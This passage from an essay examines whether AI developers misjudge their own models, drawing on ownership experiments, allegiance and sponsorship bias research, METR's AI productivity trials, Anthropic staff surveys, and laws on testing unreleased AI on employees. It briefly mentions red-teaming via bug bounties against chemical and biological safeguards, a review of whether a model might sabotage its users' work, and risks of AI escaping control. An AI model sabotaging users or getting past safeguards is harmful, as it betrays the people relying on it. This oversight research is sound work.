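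On questionnaires, the entrepreneurs reported about as much love for their firms as the fathers did for their children (4.29 and 4.19 out of 5). In brain scans, several areas involved in assessing other people were less active when fathers looked at their own child than when they looked at a child they merely knew. The entrepreneurs as a group showed no such drop, but those who felt closest to their firms tended to. Halko and colleagues suggest that love suspends critical assessment. They also offer another explanation, that a father doesn't assess his own child because he sees the child as part of himself.

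The study measured confidence with seven general-knowledge questions. Each man chose between two answers and rated his certainty from 50% to 100%. His overconfidence score was his average certainty minus the percentage he got right. In both groups, the more overconfident men had a weaker amygdala response to their own child or firm, compared with the familiar one. The amygdala is a brain region involved in processing emotion, and Halko and colleagues take the weaker response as a sign that these men were less sensitive to threats. The University of Helsinki's *Entrepreneurs love their companies like parents love their children* adds that overconfidence and repressed negative emotions may lead founders to overestimate their chances of success.

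Seven quiz questions are weak evidence for these findings. One lucky guess changes a man's score by 14 percentage points, while average overconfidence was only 8 points among the entrepreneurs and 16 among the fathers. With 21 men in a group, the entrepreneurs' correlation of −0.48 for the amygdala is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.76. It is easier to trust the simpler result that both groups rated the prospects of their own firm or child as better than average, and that the men who were most optimistic about those prospects also tended to be more overconfident on the quiz.

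Other brain scans complicate the idea that love makes parents less critical. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes a study in which the posterior cingulate cortex, one of the areas that became less active in Halko's fathers, was more active when fathers saw their own infant than when they saw a stranger's. The two results may not conflict, since Halko's study compared fathers' responses to their own child with their responses to a child they knew. Newsome, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), who scanned 32 first-time fathers for *My Baby Versus the World*, point out that a response to one's own infant could come from familiarity, from the infant's relevance to oneself or from the features of infant faces. Brain scans can't easily distinguish these explanations, let alone show that a father has stopped thinking critically.

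For safety, the most interesting difference may be in the fear the men reported. Fathers reported slightly more fear when they saw their own child than when they saw the other child, while entrepreneurs reported no more fear for their own firm than for the other one. Even if a developer loved an AI model as a father loves a child, the fear would be for the model. Blake Lemoine, for example, asked his colleagues to take care of LaMDA. That kind of love would lead a developer to protect the model, but it would give no particular reason to protect other people from it.

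### Staying with a failing project

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing project that one chose oneself. In a 1976 experiment, the organisational researcher Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, while others were told that somebody else had already chosen. When the chosen part did badly, the students who had picked it themselves gave it more money in the next round than the others did.

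This can be consistent with the Lego experiment, in which people stopped overvaluing a set once they had taken it apart. Someone can lose affection for a project and still spend more on it, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

Further spending by an AI company on a troubled model can improve safety if it pays for repairs. It becomes dangerous when releasing the model is the easiest way to justify what the company has already spent. Companies can stop, as OpenAI reportedly did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Staw's result suggests that stopping is easier for someone who didn't choose the project, which is an argument for letting a different executive decide whether to continue.

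### People judging what they made with AI

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many people who made things with AI's help felt little attachment to the result.

Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, asked 300 people to choose a goal, such as walking more or spending less time on screens. Most then got an app built by an AI model to help with it. A random half of them could ask for up to three revisions, which made no detectable difference to how much they liked the app or felt that it was theirs. Among those who could revise, the people who revised most liked their apps least. Their average sense of ownership was 3.49 out of 5 after one revision and 2.57 after three. Ahmed and colleagues think it more likely that people kept revising because their first version suited them badly, so the result doesn't show that revising put them off.

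The paper presents the experiment as evidence against the idea that effort creates attachment. One group had apps based on their personal interests and could also revise them. This group found the task the most demanding, and the paper describes it as among the lowest on ownership. But by the paper's own averages, it ranked second among the four groups with AI-built apps. The experiment was also a weak test of effort, because typing a request is much less work than assembling a box, and the AI rebuilt the entire app each time, sometimes losing parts the person had wanted to keep.

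Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people to recall one creative work they had made alone and another they had made with AI. In the second of three studies, 250 British adults rated how much love each work contained. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for the work made alone and 3.92 for the work made with AI. Participants also thought the AI-assisted work was less creative and somewhat lower in quality. However, the two works were different, and people may have used AI for the one they cared about less.

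People still seem to feel more ownership of work made with AI when they put more effort into it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories AI wrote. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that programming students who used the chatbot felt less ownership. A developer who leaves most of the coding to an AI model may likewise feel less attached to the product.

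People who adjust an AI system to their own taste are in a position more like a developer's. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people set a chatbot's personality and then used it. Afterwards, their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation generally beforehand. This comparison can't separate the effect of adjusting a chatbot from the effect of using one that works.

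*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) reports that some people found their customised AI more reliable and trustworthy because they had set its preferences and limits. It warns that "a better-behaved system is not necessarily a more accurate one". Developers could make the same mistake on a larger scale. After they train a model to behave in a certain way and see it do so, they may come to trust it in situations the training never covered.

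### From prices to safety decisions

Most of these experiments measured what people would pay for something, how much they liked it or whether it felt like theirs. None had makers decide whether their product was safe enough for other people.

People can like a system and still be careful with it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried an AI agent on five tasks. On four of them, their trust in the agent was stronger than their wish to approve its actions first. On an email task, where the agent could take an irreversible action, their wish for approval was much stronger than their trust. The students seem to have been more cautious when a mistake would be permanent. Releasing an AI system is partly permanent too, since a company can withdraw a chatbot but can't undo what it has already done to someone. But these students hadn't built the agent and had no financial stake in it.

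Some evidence suggests that ownership affects what people do as well as what they say. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them, and that this accounted for 32% of the effect of AI authorship on whether they later acted on those goals. This result concerns motivation rather than judgement. It gives a reason to expect developers to work harder on a project they feel is theirs, which could include work on its safety.

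A student who overbids for a box loses a few cents, while a developer who misjudges a model may harm many people and ruin her own reputation. These higher stakes should make her more careful. But she has also put in years of work rather than minutes, and a launch may raise the value of her shares. Norton and colleagues suspect that the ownership effect extends to expensive things, such as a house whose owner laid the brick path himself, but they didn't test this.

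A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign engineers either to adapt an AI model or to receive an identical one that somebody else had adapted. Everyone would see the same test results and then decide whether to release the model. The researchers would need about 270 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 62%, the modest bias estimated earlier. Large AI companies employ enough people to run such a test on their own staff.

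### Do makers know best?

There is a good case that makers are their own harshest critics, because they know where the flaws are. OpenAI's staff were far less impressed by ChatGPT than the public was. The ownership experiments also give this view some support. Unfinished boxes fetched much lower bids, and a developer with a long list of known bugs may never feel that a model is finished. *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (2025) cites research in which people associated makers more strongly with their successful creations than with their failed ones. A developer who thinks her model has turned out badly may therefore feel little need to defend it.

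The makers in these experiments were also mostly amateurs. Norton and colleagues had experts fold cranes but never asked them to bid for their own. Experts might have judged their own work more objectively, but expertise doesn't guarantee this. Studies of a method by the people who developed it tend to report better results than independent studies do. In the last box experiment, people who described themselves as keen on do-it-yourself valued a finished box more than an unfinished one, and so did the others. But with only 39 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two groups.

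Finding a system's faults and judging how serious they are take different skills. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system's makers notice 90% of the faults that ought to stop its release, but attachment leads them to treat only half of those as serious. They will act on 45% of the faults. Outsiders might notice only 60% but treat 80% of those as serious, and so act on 48%. If the makers look for faults and the outsiders decide which are serious, together they will act on 72%. This division of work helps whenever makers are better at finding faults and outsiders are better at judging them, but it depends on the makers reporting every fault they notice, including those they consider trivial.

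People who judge their own work harshly can also focus on the wrong faults. For example, a developer who finds her own chatbot dull is unlikely to worry that a lonely stranger will talk to it all night.

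## How developers' judgements compare with outside measurement

Experiments with storage boxes and Lego suggest that makers overvalue their work, but they don't measure how wrong makers are when something important depends on their judgement. One way to measure this is to compare the judgements of people with a stake in something with those of independent people. Researchers have done this for psychological tests, drugs and talking therapies, and more recently have made some comparisons for AI.

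### Designers of violence risk tools

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard checklists to estimate whether someone will offend again, which can help decide whether that person goes free. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examined whether nine common checklists look more accurate when their designers do the testing. It pooled 83 studies covering 30,165 people, 31% of whom went on to offend.

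The measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool scores 1. Studies that a tool's designer co-wrote averaged 6.22, while the others averaged 3.08. If a tool wrongly flagged half of the people who won't offend, it would miss about one future offender in seven with a score of 6.22, and about one in four with a score of 3.08.

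The innocent explanation is that designers use their own tools better. They may train staff more carefully, follow the manual more closely and pick the kind of people the tool was built for. Some evidence supports this. Designers looked only at violent offending in three-quarters of their samples, compared with 42% for independent teams. The designers' results also agreed closely with each other, while the independent results varied widely, as one would expect if some independent teams had used the tools in unsuitable settings.

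To account for such differences, Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnic make-up of the samples. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but its estimated size didn't shrink, so the adjustment mostly made the estimate less precise. Training and agreement between raters didn't explain the gap either, although only about a third of the samples had any report of training.

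The gap depends partly on how Singh and colleagues grouped medium-risk people. It appeared when they were grouped with high-risk people, but there was no clear gap when they were grouped with low-risk people. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, so a few unusual studies could strongly affect the result.

A prison that buys one of these tools should probably expect the independent result even if the innocent explanation is entirely correct, because its staff will use the tool without the designer.

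Designers or translators of the tool co-wrote 25 of the studies, and this was not disclosed as a conflict of interest in any of them. Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have made a disclosure that the journal left out.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether designers showed this bias. One found that they did. Another, by designers of two of the tools, did not, and neither did a master's thesis whose supervisors had designed other tools. Singh and colleagues criticise the statistics in the two that found no bias but don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Even so, the designers' involvement in both is a potential conflict of interest.

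### Company-sponsored drug trials

Money is the more familiar conflict of interest, and medical researchers have measured its effects on a much larger scale. A 2017 review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device were 27% more likely to report that it worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). This figure comes from 25 of the 75 papers, according to *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, a surgical study that quotes it. If half of independent trials were favourable, about 64% of sponsored ones would be.

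Sponsored trials could succeed more often simply because companies are good at picking drugs. A large trial is expensive, and a company would be foolish to pay for one it expected to fail. But a company could also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and the 27% figure can't separate these explanations.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials that all had some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Trials with at least one company employee among the authors were also more often favourable (91% against 79%). The difference between trials whose data only company staff had analysed and the other trials was smaller, and could easily be due to chance. These were the most cited trials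 of their period, so probably few of them were failures.

Random assignment and blinding reduce how much a sponsor's hopes can bias a drug trial while it is running, but the sponsor can still choose which drug to test, what to compare it with, and what to publish. Similarly, an AI company that runs a rigorous test can still choose which risks to test for.

### Therapists who believe in their method

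Psychotherapy researchers call their version of the problem the allegiance effect, the tendency of studies by a method's developers or supporters to report better results than independent studies. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* defines allegiance as a personal belief that a treatment works and is superior to others, so it can exist without a financial interest. Researchers can't run a double-blind trial of psychotherapy, because a therapist always knows which therapy she is giving. The paper lists several ways belief could affect a result, including enthusiasm, poor training of therapists and unpublished negative findings.

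Skill is a more plausible explanation here than for pills, since a therapist's work is a large part of the treatment, but the evidence is modest. *The D*Phase-study*, the plan for a trial comparing two therapies, cites a meta-analysis across many mental disorders, which found that how closely and competently therapists followed a method generally made no significant difference to how patients did. Studies of depression alone found a modest effect of competence.

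Unequal effort may matter more. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reviews studies that compared humanistic therapy, which relies heavily on the relationship between therapist and client, with other therapies. Many of the researchers favoured one of the other therapies, and many of the humanistic treatments were not "bona fide", meaning they fell short of the full treatment. The paper cites earlier work on depression in which a humanistic approach did as well as other therapies once the analysis controlled for the researchers' allegiance.

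The paper interprets allegiance as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas and practices, and advises against treating it as deliberate distortion. It also cites research suggesting that people who are aware of the effect may be less subject to it. A stronger remedy is for each therapy's supporters to plan and supervise their own side of a trial, so that each method gets a fair test.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

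An AI company's staff can believe sincerely in their product too. A 2025 trial by METR, the evaluator that tested GPT-5 before its release, gives reason to doubt that their daily use of the product corrects their mistakes about it.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large public software projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and most recorded their screens. At the end, they estimated how much AI had helped.

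| Who made the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the work | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it, while the programmers thought it had taken about 80.

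The programmers had the information they needed to judge how AI affected their speed, because the measured times came from their own records of how long each task took. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long. But each programmer did only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, some with AI and some without, which was too few for anyone to reliably notice a 19% difference. The researchers could detect it only by randomising which tasks were done with AI and pooling everyone's records.

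The screen recordings suggest why AI might have felt faster. When programmers could use it, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. The programmers may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear. The researchers were more confident that the programmers' optimism about AI had contributed to the slowdown. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, and presumably would have done so more often if they had known it was slowing them down.

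The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of attachment to one's own work, because the programmers hadn't built the AI tools. The outside experts, who hadn't used the tools on these tasks, made even less accurate predictions, although the researchers paid them more for accurate ones. Both groups seem to have expected that AI generally saves time. An outsider who shares a developer's expectation may therefore be no better a judge, and independence helps most when it is combined with measurement.

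Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and large and had strict quality standards, all of which made it harder for AI to help. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by Google employees with a different result. In it, 96 of the company's engineers did a complex task, some of them with the company's own AI features. AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Google had an obvious interest in that result, but random assignment and a fixed task make it much better evidence than the engineers' own impressions would be.

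### Programmers who wouldn't give up AI

According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR began another experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and the latest AI, to see whether its result still held, but came to consider the data unreliable. The comparison requires programmers to do some tasks without AI, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that they had become so dependent on it that they would not.

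METR (2026) still estimated that programmers returning from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that newly recruited ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The true saving could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. METR thought programmers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, as quoted in *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

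Users' judgement is hard to check because the people most convinced that AI helps them are the most likely to refuse the comparison that could test it. They may be right, in which case the trial underestimates the benefit. But their confidence doesn't show that they are, since the programmers in 2025 were also confident and were mistaken.

Programmers seem to have known roughly where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the new data and estimated that AI sped up the work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save a lot of time.

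METR (2026) also reports a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Tripling someone's speed cuts the time for a task by 67%, far more than either of METR's measured estimates. Some of the gap could be real, because the survey covered different people and later tools.

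METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier finding of a gap between perceived and actual gains. Like the psychotherapy research, this suggests that awareness of a bias can reduce it. But METR's staff also have an allegiance to their own well-known result, and may have overcorrected.

### Sixteen members of Anthropic's staff

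These difficulties matter more when a company uses a staff survey as safety evidence, as Anthropic has, than when it only wants to learn whether people like its tools. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge how far its models, including the new Claude Opus 4.6, could automate research and development. An AI that can do its developers' research might speed up the creation of more powerful systems, with fewer people checking each step.

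Anthropic had tests of how well a model works by itself, but Claude did so well on most of them that they no longer distinguished a capable model from a dangerous one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, and concluded that the risk was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. It said the survey results provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It criticised the number of people surveyed, the survey's framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

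The sample size is the easiest of these complaints to check. Suppose all 16 people in such a survey agree that a model can't replace a researcher. By the formula used earlier for harm to testers, up to 17% of similar colleagues could still think that it can. Even that assumes the company picked the 16 at random and that they answered independently. A few dissenters could be the people who have learned to get the most from the model, so a majority vote isn't a good way to settle the question. Anthropic can survey more of its staff, as it did in August 2026, when 1,334 of them answered a different questionnaire within four days, though fewer people may know a new model well enough to judge its research.

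It is harder to say which way such a survey would err. If staff overrate AI's help, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, they will tend to overstate what a model can do. That would make the company too cautious, and a "no" from such people would be fairly reassuring. But staff also have a reason to say "no", since they presumably know that declaring a model able to automate research could mean costly safeguards or a delay. They may also underrate a model, as OpenAI's staff did with ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

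The wording of a questionnaire can also cause problems. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a separate questionnaire about how staff use AI, begins by asking for the respondent's name. This lets researchers follow up on unclear answers, but it may discourage employees from giving unwelcome ones. The survey also asks people to estimate, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of their work involved AI 12 months earlier, which few people could remember accurately.

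According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. A company can use poor evidence and still judge correctly that the risk is low, but the same method may fail with a later model, whose risk could be higher.

### The expectations gap

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about its future.

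| | US adults | Responding staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

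박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary, explains the methods. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff and didn't weight their answers. The public could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's figure from 39% to between about 31% and 34%. The survey therefore probably understates the gap between the public and Anthropic's staff a little.

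The staff may know more, so the result doesn't show that they are biased. Nobody will know until 2030 who was right. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that private information from a job at an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They say employees they asked gave similar estimates, but they also point out that insiders can be wrong about their own products.

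A lead of 2.5 months seems too short to explain most of the gap. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, about five weeks after the first round, 44% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If opinion kept moving at that pace, the share would rise by about 11 percentage points in 2.5 months, compared with a gap of 52 points. The comparison is rough because the 2.5-month estimate was for a researcher with many friends at AI companies, and most adults are much further behind.

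Staff also have unusual experience of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Among employees followed over time, output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Staff who saw this happen might reasonably expect AI to keep improving quickly.

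In METR's 2025 trial, programmers were slower when they used AI but produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, so more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Sales and contracts are harder to inflate this way. But the employees weren't randomly assigned to adopt the tools, and those who did may have been busier or more productive for other reasons.

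Two other explanations for the gap are less flattering. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so many employees probably had high expectations before they started. High expectations of AI are also good for the company, which by October 2026 had filed to sell shares to the public. The survey doesn't show how much each contributes.

Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. This is evidence against the idea that employees were only promoting AI, since they would then have had a reason to play down job losses.

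The groups' one disagreement about the present was over how much time AI was already saving them. The staff may really have saved more, since they had good tools and work that suited them, but they were making the same kind of estimate that the programmers in METR's trial got wrong. For the study's main economic result, Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into a model to calculate the US economic growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed more to that difference than anything else.

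Anthropic ran this study of its own employees' optimism, which is a reason to look for similar results elsewhere. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell AI, has surveyed AI experts and the American public. The podcaster Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the results, reports a "night and day" gap between the public's anxiety and the experts' optimism. Pew asked broader questions than Anthropic did, and its findings suggest the difference isn't limited to one company or questionnaire.

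### Comparing company tests with outside tests

For safety, the most useful comparison would be between a company's tests of a system and an outsider's tests of the same system. Anthropic has made one such comparison. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat all of those outsiders combined at getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

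Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026. In October, the company declared that it had met its goal almost three months early. This was a better test than most because Anthropic wrote down the goal in advance and compared its system with real attempts by outsiders.

However, Anthropic also judged the result. The goal was for its internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate", which depends on how much weight someone gives each finding. A method could also find more problems overall and still miss one that an outsider would discover. The comparison would have been stronger if Anthropic had counted how many of the outsiders' findings its internal system missed, and let someone outside the company grade them.

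In other outside checks, reviewers have mostly examined companies' own evidence. When METR examined a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. The documents included a draft review by an Anthropic team whose job was to challenge the company's safety work. METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it. An outside reviewer with this kind of access can find gaps in an argument but still depends on the company for much of the evidence.

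For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Earlier agreements had sometimes required METR to submit its reports to a company for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the report, although they decided which non-public evidence METR could reveal. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but says it didn't design this pilot "to provide robust accountability".

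## Which rules cover AI testing on staff and households

The companies voluntarily let METR examine their internal models. Several bodies of law give some protection to people who try an unreleased system at work or at home, but most were written for other situations, and each protects different people.

Suppose an engineer works at a private AI company in San Francisco, and her manager asks her team to talk to an unreleased companion chatbot every evening for a month. She does this at her kitchen table, and her eight-year-old son often joins in.

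### Research on human subjects

If a federal agency funded a trial of an unreleased AI system on staff and their families, the Common Rule would probably require an ethics board to review it first. The rule generally doesn't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money.

Working with a university doesn't always lead to review by its ethics board. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what about 689,000 users saw to test whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. Cornell University researchers helped design the study, but Cornell's ethics board decided it didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal that published the results later acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

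The Food and Drug Administration's rules depend on the product, regardless of who funds the testing. A company that presents its chatbot as a treatment for depression may be making a medical device, and a trial of it on people would then generally need an ethics board's approval. If the company presents the same chatbot as a friendly companion, those rules probably don't apply, even if the engineer's conversations with it are identical, because Congress excluded most general wellness software from the definition of a device in 2016.

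Some states go further than federal law. Maryland requires all research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. California, where many AI companies are based, has its own law on consent to experiments, but it covers only medical ones.

It makes sense to exempt ordinary product testing from ethics review, because otherwise a bakery would have to consult an ethics board before asking its staff to try a new loaf. But who pays for a trial is a poor guide to its risk, and a month of nightly conversations with a companion chatbot is more like a psychology experiment than a taste test.

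Even a federally funded trial might not need full review, because the Common Rule exempts some studies in which adults agree to a brief, harmless behavioural task. An afternoon with a chatbot could qualify, though a month probably wouldn't. The exemption doesn't cover children, so if the rule applied at all, a child could get more protection than a parent in the same trial.

### Safety at work and at home

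The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. A robot strong enough to fracture a skull, as Robert Gruendel alleges Figure AI's was, could well be such a hazard. A chatbot that makes its testers lonely or dependent is much harder to bring under the Act, since the harm isn't physical.

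This duty extends to some work at home. Under a policy from 2000, federal inspectors don't inspect home offices, but employers are responsible for hazards from equipment they provide for other home workplaces. A robot maker that asks an engineer to run a prototype in her kitchen as part of her job therefore probably owes her a reasonably safe one, but the Act doesn't give her son this protection.

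British law covers more people. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect people they don't employ from risks the business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty at least arguably covers an employee's child.

If an unreleased AI system injures an employee and her young son in the United States, the son may have the stronger legal claim. His mother would usually receive workers' compensation without proving fault, but in return she generally couldn't sue her employer for negligence. Her son could sue, but a parent would normally have to bring the case for him, so his mother might end up helping to sue her own employer. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and if the harm is psychological, it may be very hard to prove that a chatbot caused it.

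### Personal data

Data protection law covers the most people, including a guest who walks past a robot's camera. It protects them from misuse of their information but barely addresses whether the system is good for them.

If the engineer works in Paris, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires her employer to have a legal basis for keeping her conversations. Her consent counts only if she gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, considers this unlikely for most employees, because they may fear what will happen if they refuse. Its 2020 guidelines give an exception in which a film crew is coming to part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear can move to equivalent desks elsewhere without penalty, so those who stay have consented freely. An AI company could similarly offer other work to people who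 don't want to test the chatbot.

The company could also rely on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in testing its product. That is harder with a companion chatbot because people tell it about their moods and illnesses, and the GDPR restricts the use of health data more tightly than other personal data. The obvious exception is explicit consent, which has the same problem as ordinary consent.

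The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, such as a mother filming her son for the family, but the exemption doesn't cover her employer if the company collects the recordings to train a robot.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California lets employees see and delete much of the information their employers hold about them, though deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A federal law on children's privacy requires many online services to get a parent's permission before collecting data from a child under 13. It is unclear whether this law covers an unreleased prototype. If it does, the parent giving permission can be an engineer at the company that wants the data. European law also relies on parental consent for younger children, and has the same weakness when the parent is the developer.

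### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newer laws deal with AI directly, and some mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four laws and bills, including two state laws signed in late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Companies must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

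These laws are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Harm to a household of four would fall below the casualty threshold. If a chatbot slowly made a thousand testers depressed, that wouldn't count either, because there would be no single incident. SB 53's main duties also apply only to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a maker of home robots may be exempt.

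The California law could protect a single tester because it requires companies to report a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. But its new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only tried the chatbot would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Kwon and Casper.

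Kwon and Casper also find that the state laws give companies a lot of discretion. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. A federal bill they examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow regulators to request code and data, but its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system.

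The companies' compliance documents have the same emphasis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says the company is still at an early stage of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, a risk much closer to what might happen to a lonely tester over a month of evening chats.

A law on catastrophes can reasonably ignore small trials, and a state agency couldn't review every prototype that somebody takes home. But no other law clearly covers the tester's side of these trials.

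### Does the EU AI Act apply before release?

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act would apply during such a period.

The EU AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. On a plain reading, a company does this when it gives its European staff a new AI system for everyday work. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output.

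One of the two main exclusions covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exclusion narrow, and a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would probably not qualify. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. If giving a system to staff counts as putting it into service, this second exclusion ends when they start using it. Otherwise, it may last until release. Pistillo thinks the provisions can be consistent if each is given its most plausible meaning, so the uncertainty may shrink as regulators and courts interpret them.

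The Act's testing exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, the Act sets rules for these tests like those for a clinical trial. The company must submit a plan to the authorities. Participants must give informed consent, can leave at any time without giving a reason and can ask for their data to be deleted. Vulnerable people, including children, need appropriate protection. A test can normally last no more than six months.

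This is the closest any of these AI laws comes to treating testers as research subjects. But "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as hiring, policing and education, so it would usually include software that grades schoolwork but generally not a chatbot that makes up stories with a child.

### What researchers want companies to disclose

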